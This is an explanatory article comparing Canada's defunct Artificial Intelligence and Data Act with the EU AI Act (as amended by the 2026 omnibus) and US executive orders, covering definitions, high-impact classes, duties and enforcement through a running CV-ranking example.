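# Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act compared with the EU AI Act

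## The Canadian bill and the laws it was compared with

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA, was a Canadian federal bill that would have regulated artificial intelligence in the private sector. The government introduced it on 16 June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, whose other two parts concerned privacy. It died in January 2025 without becoming law. Its heaviest duties would have fallen on those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems, who would have had to look for risks of harm and of biased output (roughly, unjustified discrimination), reduce those risks, keep records, and notify the minister if a system caused or was likely to cause material harm.

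Lawyers were comparing the bill with the European Union's AI Act within weeks. In its *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, published after the bill, the Government of Canada wrote that it had designed AIDA's risk-based approach to align with international norms, including the EU Act. It also wanted Canadian firms to be able to sell abroad without having to meet conflicting rules. The United States had no general AI statute, so writers compared the two laws with a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and, later, with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023.

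### From introduction to prorogation

Two of the three parts of Bill C-27 came from an earlier privacy bill that had died before the 2021 election. The third, AIDA, was new. Scassa (2023), a professor of information law at the University of Ottawa, writes in *Regulating AI in Canada* that it surprised many because the government had held no public discussion or consultation on it. Even the prime minister's December 2021 instructions to the industry minister mentioned AI only in connection with standards, research and innovation. Scassa contrasts AIDA with Canada's private-sector privacy statute of 2000, whose core was a code that industry and other groups had already worked out together.

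The government planned to consult on the regulations after the bill passed. Its companion document set out six months of consultation, twelve months of drafting, three more months of consultation on the drafts and three months for the rules to take effect. This would have taken two years from the day the bill became law, so AIDA would have applied no earlier than 2025. The order matters more than it would for most bills because AIDA left so much to regulations, including the definition of "high-impact". Parliament would have voted on the bill before these details were public.

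On 24 April 2023 the House of Commons approved the bill at second reading, the vote on its general principle. Members voted on AIDA separately from the privacy parts, then sent the whole bill to the industry committee. On 28 November 2023 the minister sent the committee a long set of proposed amendments, which would, among other changes, have written classes of high-impact system into the bill. The entry for the *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* on openparliament.ca shows the bill still in committee when the session ended in January 2025. Prorogation, the formal end of a session, kills any government bill that has not passed, so C-27 died and the House never adopted the 2023 amendments.

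### What each law rested on and whom it could reach

Canada's constitution divides lawmaking between Parliament and the provinces, and it does not assign artificial intelligence to either. Parliament can regulate trade that crosses provincial or national borders, and the drafters based AIDA on that power. The bill's first stated purpose was to regulate "international and interprovincial trade and commerce" in AI systems. Its second was to prohibit conduct that might cause serious harm, which sounds like criminal law, another federal power. Scassa reads the bill as still relying mainly on the trade power, since it tied its duties to activities carried out in the course of cross-border trade.

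The drafters had reasons to be careful. Parliament had limited the 2000 privacy statute to "commercial activity" for the same constitutional reason, but Quebec still announced a court challenge in 2003, which it later dropped. In 2020 the Supreme Court split over whether Parliament could outlaw genetic discrimination.

The privacy law's solution would not have worked unchanged in AIDA. A privacy law can apply based on whether a particular exchange of data is commercial, but AIDA was meant to catch problems while a company was still designing a system, before any exchange took place. Scassa therefore reasons that the test would have applied to the organisation. If it was a for-profit business with customers outside its home province or country, its AI work in Canada would presumably have been covered. This test would have had some odd results. A firm that sold only within its own province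 would not have been covered. A foreign developer would have come under the bill once its system reached Canadian customers, possibly years after the design work that the bill was supposed to govern. A Quebec company selling across provincial lines would have had to follow both Quebec's and the federal rules on anonymising data.

AIDA also did not apply to federal government institutions, or to any product, service or activity under the control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies. Cabinet could have exempted more departments and agencies by regulation. A supplier that built a system for a federal department might still have had duties at the design stage, but the department using it would have had none, and neither would a department that built its own. Scassa objects in particular to the breadth of the defence exclusion, which would have covered recruitment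 and staff management as well as weapons. The Department of National Defence had drawn press coverage in 2020 for contracting for an AI tool to help with hiring.

The constitution explains why AIDA could not govern provincial governments or business that stays inside one province, but not why it excluded federal departments, which Parliament can regulate. Scassa attributes that exclusion to a Canadian habit of writing separate rules for the public and private sectors, as in privacy law, where the two regimes belong to different ministers and have been reformed on different timetables. A Treasury Board directive on automated decisions already applied to AI in federal departments. It is a real safeguard, but as an internal government policy it can be rewritten without going to Parliament.

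The EU Act, by contrast, is a regulation for the single market. It applies directly in every member state and aims to let AI systems circulate in the Union under one set of rules, which gives no reason to exclude governments. Ropes & Gray's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024), a law firm's guide, defines "provider" to include any "public authority, agency or other body" that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. The Commission's original proposal exempted systems used *exclusively* for military purposes, and Scassa points to that adverb as the difference from Canada's blanket exclusion. If a border agency built its own tool to score travellers for risk, it would be responsible for the tool under the EU Act, whereas AIDA would not have applied.

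The EU proposal also covered providers who sold into the Union, wherever they were based, and providers and users abroad if their system's output was used in the Union. A Toronto company with European customers therefore had to consider the EU Act whether or not AIDA became law.

Executive Order 14110 was a presidential directive, not legislation. A president can instruct federal agencies but can bind private companies only where Congress has granted the power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, including on how much computation they used in training. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a study of AI regulation in five jurisdictions, counts the order as binding regulation mainly because of this duty. Most of the order's other provisions directed federal agencies, so it regulated the government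 closely and private business very little, which was nearly the reverse of AIDA.

### The EU timetable since the 2026 omnibus

The EU Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its rules due to apply in stages. In 2026 the EU postponed the most important stage through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed the regulation in November 2025. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, followed on 29 June. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July as the date it took effect, which was six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline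 for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rules | Original date | Date since the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency rules | 2 August 2026 | unchanged, but 2 December 2026 for marking synthetic content from certain systems already on sale |
| Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
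| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, the EU Act's requirements for high-risk systems, the part of the Act that AIDA most resembled, do not yet apply. This is partly because companies were supposed to be able to show compliance by following technical standards, and the standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first finished standard appeared only in October 2026.

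Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, calls the omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that Brussels only gave itself more time. Judging by the new dates, that seems about right for the listed uses. It is less accurate for the omnibus as a whole. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the law's adoption, also describes a new prohibition, an exemption of machinery from the Act's direct application, and a way to limit the Act where a sector's own law already has similar requirements.

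### The American orders after 14110

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed an order on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI. The administration's site, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, also lists later orders from 2025 on data-centre permits, exports of American AI and "woke AI" in the federal government.

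Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, on a national policy framework for AI, is the most relevant order for a comparison with Canada. The web address of the White House page for the order refers to "eliminating state law obstruction" of national AI policy. In 2023, Scassa had suggested that federalism might partly explain the American preference for voluntary frameworks, and noted that the states remained free to act and many had begun to. Two years later, the federal government was treating that freedom as an obstacle. Canada's drafters also had to work within a federal system, and they responded by keeping their bill narrow.

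Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June 2026 and is closer in subject to Biden's reporting duty. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyber operations. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or pre-clearance. Biden's order had required developers to hand over information, whereas this one provides for voluntary access to the model itself.

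On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a further order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" instead, and that technology executives signed a separate accord the same day. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

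### Which texts the comparisons used

All three laws that the Canadian bill was compared with kept changing, and each published comparison describes them at a different stage, which explains much of the apparent disagreement among the comparisons.

The earliest of the four main comparisons is a table by two Canadian lawyers in *Comparison of key provisions in Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Hearn and Young, 3 August 2022). It compares the bill as introduced with the Commission's proposal of April 2021, so both columns describe drafts. The EU column has four risk levels and a list of eight high-risk areas, while the Canadian column has a single sentence leaving the criteria to regulations. The EU column has no chapter on general-purpose models because Parliament and the Council added that later.

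Scassa also wrote about the 2022 bill, before the minister proposed any changes and while the EU Act was still a draft. For the United States, she compared the bill with the NIST framework, since Biden had not yet signed his executive order on AI. The version she calls "almost a regulatory blank cheque" had no list of high-impact systems.

In *The Canadian AIDA and the EU AI Act*, Beardwood (2024) compared the 2023 amendments with the final EU Act and found the two "increasingly aligned". He thought this was good news for the industry but warned that the remaining differences could trap the unwary. His finding doesn't contradict Scassa, because the amendments had filled in some of what the original bill left blank. His comparison now needs qualifying, since the Canadian bill was never adopted and the EU has since amended its Act.

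*Comparing Apples to Oranges*, from May 2025, is the most systematic of the four. It codes the EU Act, Executive Order 14110, AIDA, China's interim measures on generative AI and a Brazilian bill on eleven metrics, including adoption status, reach, enforcement, sanctions and stakeholder consultation. The researchers kept only metrics that different readers could apply without much discretion, and they refined the scheme through interviews with regulators and independent experts from each jurisdiction. This makes the coding more consistent than a lawyer's impression, but it leaves out whatever is hard to code.

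When the study appeared, two of the five instruments it compared were already defunct. Its introduction notes that the American order had been revoked and argues that a good taxonomy should outlast such political changes. That is reasonable for studying how governments design AI rules, but much less so for a reader who wants to know which rules are binding. A smaller problem is that the study cites AIDA without a date, so the citation alone does not show whether the researchers coded the 2022 bill or the version with the 2023 amendments. The two versions differ greatly in which systems they cover.

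## Which AI systems each law covers and what it requires

Suppose a Toronto company sells employers in Canada and Europe a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. Recruiters use the ranking to decide whom to interview. The company's duties under each law depend on whether the tool counts as AI, whether the law covers the harm it might cause, and whether it belongs to a group of systems with special duties.

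### What counts as AI and what counts as harm

The 2022 bill defined an AI system partly by technique. In the wording that the law firm AHBL reproduces, it was a system that "autonomously or partly autonomously, processes data related to human activities" through a genetic algorithm, a neural network, machine learning "or another technique". The last phrase meant that the list of techniques excluded almost nothing. But the system had to be at least partly autonomous and process data related to human activities, so the bill might not have covered software that predicted pump failures from vibration readings.

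The 2023 amendments dropped both limits. They defined an AI system as one that, "using a model, makes inferences in order to generate output". Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), the department that wrote the bill, explained in a guide to the amendments that inference would distinguish AI from ordinary computing and bring the bill closer to the OECD's new definition. The amended bill would have covered the pump software. It probably would not have covered a filter that discarded applicants without a driving licence, because such a filter only applies a fixed rule. The CV-ranking tool meets either definition.

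The EU changed its definition in much the same way. In *Regulating AI in Canada and the EU*, Whiteside compared the Canadian bill with the Commission's 2021 draft, which listed machine learning, logic-based and statistical approaches. She thought it quite possible that the negotiators would change the definition and bring the two laws closer together, and they did. The definition in Article 3 of the final Act also depends on whether a system infers how to generate its output. It adds that the system operates with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment.

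The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the industry committee to remove "another technique" from the amended definition. The replacement it offered was identical to the definition the minister had already proposed.

The laws differ more in the harms they cover. AIDA defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. It treated biased output separately, defining it as output that directly or indirectly treats someone worse, without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex. The EU Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Whiteside points out that it also counts environmental damage and disruption of critical infrastructure among the serious incidents that companies must report.

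Scassa objects that AIDA's definition of harm leaves out harm to groups. A racially biased hiring system denies some applicants jobs, but it also has collective effects such as continued poverty and alienation. Some bias is also obvious only in the aggregate. For example, a CV-ranking tool might mark down applicants from one community so slightly that none of them could prove it kept them from getting an interview, even though the pattern would be clear across ten thousand applications. Scassa notes that the federal government's own directive on automated decisions and the American NIST framework both take account of effects on communities.

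Her objection is a little too strong when applied to biased output, because the prohibited grounds are group characteristics and an auditor would look for bias by comparing groups. But it holds for harm in general. A system that damaged public trust in elections without injuring anyone in particular would have caused no "harm" under AIDA.

The government responded in 2023 by proposing that, before adding, changing or removing a class on the list of high-impact uses, cabinet would have to consider the class's possible effects on the economy, society and individuals, including their rights under human rights treaties. Cabinet would also have had to weigh how severe and widespread those effects were, the circumstances of the people affected, and whether another law already dealt with the problem.

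This answered only part of the objection. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023), which merges the amendments into the original bill, shows that the definition of harm did not change. A company would have had to assess a high-impact system's "adverse impacts", an undefined term that might have included effects on society. But it would have had to mitigate only the risks of harm to individuals and of biased output.

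### How a system becomes high-impact or high-risk

Under the 2022 bill, the Toronto company would have had to assess whether its tool was high-impact using criteria that cabinet had not yet written, so its lawyer could not have given it an answer. Under the 2023 amendments, a system was high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably fall within a class on a list attached to the Act. The first class was employment, including recruitment and hiring, so the CV-ranking tool was plainly covered.

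The technology lawyer Barry Sookman criticised the list after the minister announced it but before the full amendments appeared. He complained that it had no criteria for adding classes and no minimum level of harm. He contrasted the lack of a minimum with Canada's consumer product safety law, which is concerned with "unreasonable" hazards. The published text added criteria but still no minimum, so a tool that ranked applicants for a summer job would have been classed as high-impact, the same as one that ranked surgeons.

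The department answered that duties would scale with risk, so a low-risk use within a class would need very little mitigation. This approach might have worked, but it depended on regulations that nobody had drafted.

The EU Act divides systems into four groups:

- **Prohibited practices**, such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation.
- **High-risk systems**, which companies may sell only if they meet detailed requirements.
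- **Systems with transparency duties**, such as chatbots and tools that generate synthetic content.
- **Everything else**, which the Act leaves largely alone apart from a general duty to support staff in understanding AI.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added prohibitions on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. These prohibitions can apply to a general image generator. A company may not sell one if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification.

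AIDA had no equivalent bans. As Scassa notes, it prohibited no technology, and developers who followed its rules were free to innovate. It did create an offence of making a system available while knowing it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless as to whether it was, if the harm then occurred. But the offence depended on the person's conduct and the resulting harm, not on the type of system.

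Many comparisons say that AIDA had risk tiers like the EU's. The law firm Blakes described the 2022 bill as taking a "harm-based approach" like the European proposal, which is accurate but vague. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* goes further, saying that the Canadian, European and Brazilian frameworks all sort applications into tiers with proportional obligations.

The 2022 version of AIDA classed each system as either high-impact or not, and placed a few lighter duties on everyone, such as keeping records. The 2023 amendments added categories but did not rank them by risk. Any system that a person might mistake for a human had to identify itself as AI. General-purpose systems had their own rules because they had such a broad range of uses, and a system could be both general-purpose and high-impact. AIDA's obligations are more fairly described as proportional than tiered, since the amendments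 allowed regulations to treat different categories of system differently.

### The seven classes and the EU's lists

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU Act in two ways. Annex III lists uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex I lists product-safety laws, and an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an independent assessment before sale. The Canadian amendments had only a list of uses.

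| Canadian class (2023 amendments) | Closest EU high-risk category | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employment decisions | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation, monitoring of workers | Small |
| 2. Whether, at what cost and in what order to provide services | Public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance | Canada covers any service |
| 3. Biometric identification without consent; assessment of behaviour or state of mind | Remote identification, sorting by sensitive traits, emotion recognition | Canada adds behaviour |
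| 4. Moderation and ranking of online content | None | Canada only |
| 5. Health care and emergency services | Emergency calls and patient triage; medical devices through Annex I | Canada excludes medical devices |
| 6. Decisions by courts and administrative bodies | Help for judges in researching and applying the law | Canada includes administrative bodies |
| 7. Assistance to police and other peace officers | Five specific uses, such as assessing the risk of reoffending | Canada covers any police use |

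The EU also lists critical infrastructure, education, migration and systems intended to influence votes. Canada had no classes for these, although a university's admissions software might have been covered under "services".

The most obvious objection to the word "services" was that it covered too much. The department was thinking of practices such as redlining, in which a business withholds services from people because of the neighbourhood they live in. But the wording was not limited to such practices, and Sookman observed that it lacked the EU's word "essential". The Canadian Chamber of Commerce said it could cover home maintenance or entertainment. On a literal reading, the Chamber was right, because software that decided which customer a plumber should visit first would have been high-impact.

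The Chamber's proposed change was weaker than its criticism. It wanted to limit the class to government services, which would have left out private lenders and insurers. The EU covers both, and the Chamber's own submission named credit and insurance among the uses that a good definition should include.

It also objected to the employment class, proposing to cover only decisions that no human reviews and that have a material legal or similar effect. This would have excluded the CV-ranking tool, since recruiters review its ranking. The EU list has no such condition and expressly includes systems that "analyse and filter job applications". The EU Act does let a provider show that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, but this exception does not cover systems that profile people, including the CV-ranking tool.

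Social-media ranking was the most unusual Canadian class. The department argued that these systems influence what people see and can say, and can affect children psychologically, even where no single post does measurable harm. The Chamber replied that no other jurisdiction classed content ranking as high-impact AI. The EU AI Act doesn't, but the EU regulates ranking under a separate law. Sookman points to the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks and undergo independent audits. Europe and the UK passed separate laws on online harm after long public debates, and he thought it wrong for Canada to settle the issue through AI regulations.

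Canada left out medical devices because Health Canada already reviews them before sale. In the EU, software that reads X-rays is high-risk if medical device law requires an independent assessment. A website giving health advice would have been high-impact in Canada, but Annex III of the EU AI Act does not list it.

The omnibus has since brought the EU closer to Canada's reasoning. It requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit the AI Act's requirements because a product law already gives equal or better protection.

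The Chamber's conclusion that AIDA's scope was "materially broader" than the EU's high-risk category is correct for services, content ranking and policing. AIDA's scope was narrower for medical devices, infrastructure and migration, and the exclusion of federal institutions narrowed it further.

### What developers and operators would have had to do

The 2022 bill put its duties on the "person responsible", which could mean whoever designed a system, developed it, made it available or managed its operation. Developers worried about answering for what customers did after a sale. The 2023 amendments therefore gave separate duties to those who supply a machine learning model for a high-impact system, those who first make the system available, and those who manage its operations. The EU Act draws a similar line between a "provider", roughly the developer, and a "deployer", the organisation using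 the system. The CV-ranking tool would have met these duties:

| Stage | 2022 bill | 2023 amendments | EU Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Assess whether the tool is high-impact; set up measures against harm and bias | Assess intended and foreseeable uses; mitigate risks and test the measures; build in human oversight; ensure reliability; write a manual | Manage risks; meet data-quality criteria; document the design; build in human oversight; complete a conformity assessment |
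| In use | Monitor the measures; publish a plain description | The operator tests its own measures, supervises the tool, collects users' feedback and publishes a description | The vendor monitors performance; the employer follows the instructions and assigns human oversight |
| If something goes wrong | Notify the minister of actual or likely material harm | Stop the tool after serious harm, or if safeguards against it fail, and report to the AI and Data Commissioner | The vendor reports serious incidents to the authorities |

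Under the 2023 amendments, the Toronto company's duties would have begun only when it put the tool on the market or into use, so it would have had none during research and development. Scassa had criticised the 2022 bill for imposing no duty to ensure that data were fit for their purpose. The amendments would have required the company to take "measures respecting the data" used to develop a model, but left the content of those measures to regulations.

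The EU Act itself contains much more detail about data. Training data must meet criteria for relevance and representativeness, and the provider must examine them for bias. A vendor can hardly check whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing which applicants belong to it. The omnibus lets providers process such sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that other data would not be enough, and requires them to delete the data afterwards.

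Under the EU AI Act, providers of most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The vendor would have to complete a set procedure and sign a declaration, but would not need an outside inspector. Canada's amendments also required no independent assessment of a high-impact system before sale, so for this tool the conformity assessment is a smaller difference between the two laws than it sounds.

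The operator's duty to check the vendor's work was weaker than the government suggested. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada wrote that operators would have to ensure that a system met the earlier requirements. The amendment imposed this duty only if there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had not met one of them, so an employer with no cause for suspicion could have relied on the vendor.

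Operators would have had to shut a system down if it had caused serious harm or if their safeguards against serious harm were not working. The department's guide also applied this to "near misses", where only luck or outside intervention had prevented the harm.

Executive Order 14110 put no duty on the CV tool's vendor. Sookman notes that the order dealt with AI in employment, but it did so through instructions to federal agencies. American employers still had to obey existing discrimination law. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* cites, for example, federal guidance on how hiring software could violate the Americans with Disabilities Act.

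### General-purpose AI

A CV-ranking tool may well run on another company's large language model, so rules on general-purpose AI can also apply. The 2022 bill had no such rules. The 2023 amendments defined a general-purpose system as one designed to be used or adapted for use in many fields and for many purposes, including some its developers had not considered.

Amended section 7 set requirements for the period before anyone first made such a system available. The supplier had to assess foreseeable uses, mitigate the risks, test the mitigation and prepare a plain description of the system. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the supplier had to make "best efforts" to let the public identify the output as AI-made, either unaided or with free software. A qualified third party then had to assess whether the supplier had done all this.

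This last requirement applied to every general-purpose system, whatever its size or capability, so a start-up's small chatbot would have needed an outside assessor while the CV-ranking tool would not. The amendments also treated a system as new if a change could make its safeguards less effective or create different risks, so a major update would probably have needed another assessment. The department's guide to the amendments leaves the third-party requirement out of its summary of section 7.

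The appendix to *Comparing Apples to Oranges* describes the original bill, because it says that AIDA does not define general-purpose AI and quotes the 2022 duty to notify the minister. The paper's main text, however, says that Canada added provisions on general-purpose AI.

The EU Act regulates the general-purpose models that underlie AI systems. All providers of these models must document them, with some exceptions for open-source models, and must adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Heavier duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents, apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

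Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers had to include safety tests in their reports but did not need approval to release a model. Ten thousand processors, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach the EU threshold in about 12 days and the American one in just under four months. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* puts the American threshold slightly above frontier models such as GPT-4.1, and warns that industry lobbying can produce thresholds just above the models already on sale.

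The Canadian Chamber of Commerce cited the EU's grading as an argument against section 7, and that point is sound. It also argued that a model's developer cannot foresee every use, and that the businesses deploying the model are better placed to deal with the risks. This argument is weaker, because section 7 covered only "reasonably foreseeable" uses, and a developer can easily foresee that a chatbot might be used to rank CVs.

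Responsibility is harder to assign when an employer asks a general chatbot, instead of a specialist tool, to rank CVs even though the chatbot's terms forbid it. The Canadian government expected suppliers to use such terms to block high-impact uses. But the amendments classified systems as high-impact by their "intended uses" without specifying whose intention counted, so it is unclear whether the employer would have had any high-impact duties. Under the EU Act, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

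## Who enforces the rules and how independent they are

Suppose a journalist tests the Toronto company's CV-ranking tool and finds that it marks down applicants from one community. Under AIDA, the industry minister would have had most of the responsibility for establishing whether the company broke the law, making it fix the tool and deciding on a penalty. In the EU, who is responsible depends partly on who made the AI model inside the tool.

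### An investigation under the 2022 bill

The bill's text, in the Government of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3* (2022), would have let the minister demand general descriptions of the company's safeguards and its reasons for classing the tool as high-impact or not, without any suspicion of wrongdoing. To demand more detailed records, the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the tool could cause harm or biased output. To require an audit, the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the company had already broken a duty or disobeyed an order for records. Scassa writes that the minister could not act without reasonable grounds to believe there had been a breach, but this overlooks both kinds of demand for records.

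The minister could have ordered a company to audit itself or to hire a third party to do it. This made the bill more lenient than Scassa's description of an audit by a third party that the company would choose and pay for. Regulations would have set the auditor's qualifications, and the company would have paid in either case. The bill gave government inspectors no power to enter the company's offices or test the tool.

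After the audit, the minister could order the company to deal with anything in the auditor's report. The minister also had a separate emergency power to stop a high-impact system, but only if it posed a "serious risk of imminent harm". AIDA's definition of harm did not include biased output, so to stop a discriminatory hiring tool, the minister would have had to argue that rejected applicants were about to suffer economic loss or psychological harm. That argument might have worked, but it is indirect. Once the minister filed an order in the Federal Court, it could be enforced like an order of that court.

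The minister could delegate all of these powers to an AI and Data Commissioner, but did not have to appoint one. The Commissioner would have been a senior official in the minister's own department whose role was to assist the minister.

### What the 2023 amendments added

The amendments moved the investigation from the minister to the Commissioner and strengthened it. Under Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's draft motions, the Commissioner could demand the company's accountability framework, a written account of who manages the system's risks and how. The Commissioner could also ask whether the company considered its tool high-impact and then had to state in writing whether that assessment was right.

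An audit no longer required evidence of a past breach, only reasonable grounds to believe that a breach was likely. The Commissioner could carry out the audit directly, enter any premises except a home, copy data and test the system. To test the CV-ranking tool, an inspector could have submitted pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. The company would have paid for the audit only if it had to do the work itself or hire an independent auditor.

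The amendments kept and widened the minister's power to order remedies. If a company could not bring an AI system into compliance, the minister could order it off the market without having to show imminent harm. This fixed a weakness in the 2022 bill, which had required the minister to show such harm. The amendments also extended the emergency power to general-purpose systems, although the harm had to be serious as well as imminent.

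The drafters seem to have overlooked the Commissioner in the offence of obstructing an investigation, which still applied only to obstructing the minister, anyone acting on the minister's behalf or an independent auditor. A court might have treated the Commissioner as acting for the minister, but that would have been awkward for an office that was supposed to have some independence.

### The dispute over independence

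Scassa's main objection is that AIDA put oversight in the department responsible for supporting the Canadian AI industry. The department's minister would have both written some of the regulations and enforced them. AIDA's commissioner would have had no independence or security of tenure, unlike other federal commissioners, who have their own agencies and statutory powers. The bill allowed for an advisory committee, but Scassa points out that it did not set the committee's membership or the chair's term, and it let the minister decide whether to publish the committee's advice.

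The industry department's conflict of interest comes more from its mission than from its being a government department. Its job includes helping AI companies grow, and an order to withdraw a successful Canadian product would hurt one of the companies it is trying to help. Other Canadian departments also enforce safety rules. Health Canada reviews medical devices, for example, but its main job is to protect health, and few people would call that review a conflict of interest.

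In its November 2023 guide to the amendments, the department acknowledged that many stakeholders thought the minister had too many powers, and that some saw a conflict between enforcement and economic development. It replied that the Commissioner's office would be a centre of expertise, structurally separate from the department's other activities. The office would stay inside the department, but the Commissioner would carry out "key statutory functions independently".

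Some of the changes would have made it harder for a minister to use audits for political purposes. The Commissioner would have had to refuse a minister's request for an audit if there were no reasonable grounds for it, and explain the refusal in writing. The Commissioner would also have published an annual report on enforcement, and could have exchanged information with the Privacy Commissioner, the Canadian Human Rights Commission and other regulators.

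The amendments did much less about the opposite risk, that a minister would protect a company. The Commissioner could investigate the CV-ranking tool and find clear discrimination, but only the minister could order the company to fix it, and the amendments did not require the minister to act or to give reasons for not acting. They also gave the Commissioner no fixed term. If the post was vacant, its powers went to the minister, so a minister who preferred not to have a Commissioner could leave it empty.

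The amendments therefore only partly met the objection, on investigation but not on remedies. Cabinet could have gone further without changing the bill, which already allowed it to put a different minister in charge of AIDA. The justice minister, for example, would not have had the same duty to promote the industry. But the government's letter shows that it planned to keep the Commissioner in the industry department.

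Scassa also suggests that Parliament could have given the Canadian Human Rights Commission, which already has experience with discrimination, a clearer and more active role in regulating discriminatory bias. That role would have suited the hiring case but would not have covered AIDA's rules on physical or economic harm.

### National authorities and the EU's AI Office

The EU splits enforcement between national market surveillance authorities, which check products and systems on sale in each country, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus that amended the Act, also gave the AI Office sole authority over many systems built on those models.

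If the Toronto company built its tool on another company's language model, a national authority would handle the case. If a large AI developer built the same tool on its own model, the AI Office would investigate the developer, while the national authority would still oversee an unrelated employer using the tool. The omnibus makes exceptions for some systems, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. It also gives the AI Office responsibility for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

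The AI Office's powers over these systems resemble those in Canada's 2023 amendments, but they go further. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. They must get a judge's authorisation where national law requires it, whereas the Canadian text did not require a warrant for business premises. The Office can order a company to fix its system and impose a fine without going through a minister. It must first send the company its preliminary findings, and must publish its decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

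Notified bodies are organisations that governments designate to assess certain high-risk systems, such as some biometric systems and AI in regulated products, before they are sold. The CV-ranking tool would not need one because its vendor can do the assessment itself. When the AI Office supervises a system that needs an outside assessment, the Commission now assigns the work to a notified body and the provider pays. Companies would also have paid for Canada's audits, but they would have chosen the auditor.

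Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the article does not expressly require governments to put the authorities outside their ministries. The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a national authority, so its position is similar to that of the Canadian Commissioner. It supports innovation as well as enforcing the rules, and the omnibus allows it to run a sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies test new systems.

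Scassa's objection therefore also applies to Brussels, but less strongly. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a company, the Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. National authorities also keep their own cases. In Canada, a company could presumably have challenged an order in court under general administrative law, but no outside regulator could have made the minister explain a decision not to act.

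*Comparing Apples to Oranges* describes enforcement in both Canada and the EU as largely centralised. This is accurate for Canada, where one department would have handled almost all enforcement. For the EU before the omnibus, it was accurate for general-purpose models but misleading for most high-risk systems, which were the responsibility of authorities in 27 countries. The omnibus has since made EU enforcement more centralised, although a national authority would still oversee the Toronto company's tool.

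### Enforcement so far

EU governments had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which national office would act as the single point of contact. Only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The delay matters less for the CV-ranking tool because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027. Even then, the rules will not cover a tool already on sale before that date unless its design changes significantly or public authorities are meant to use it.

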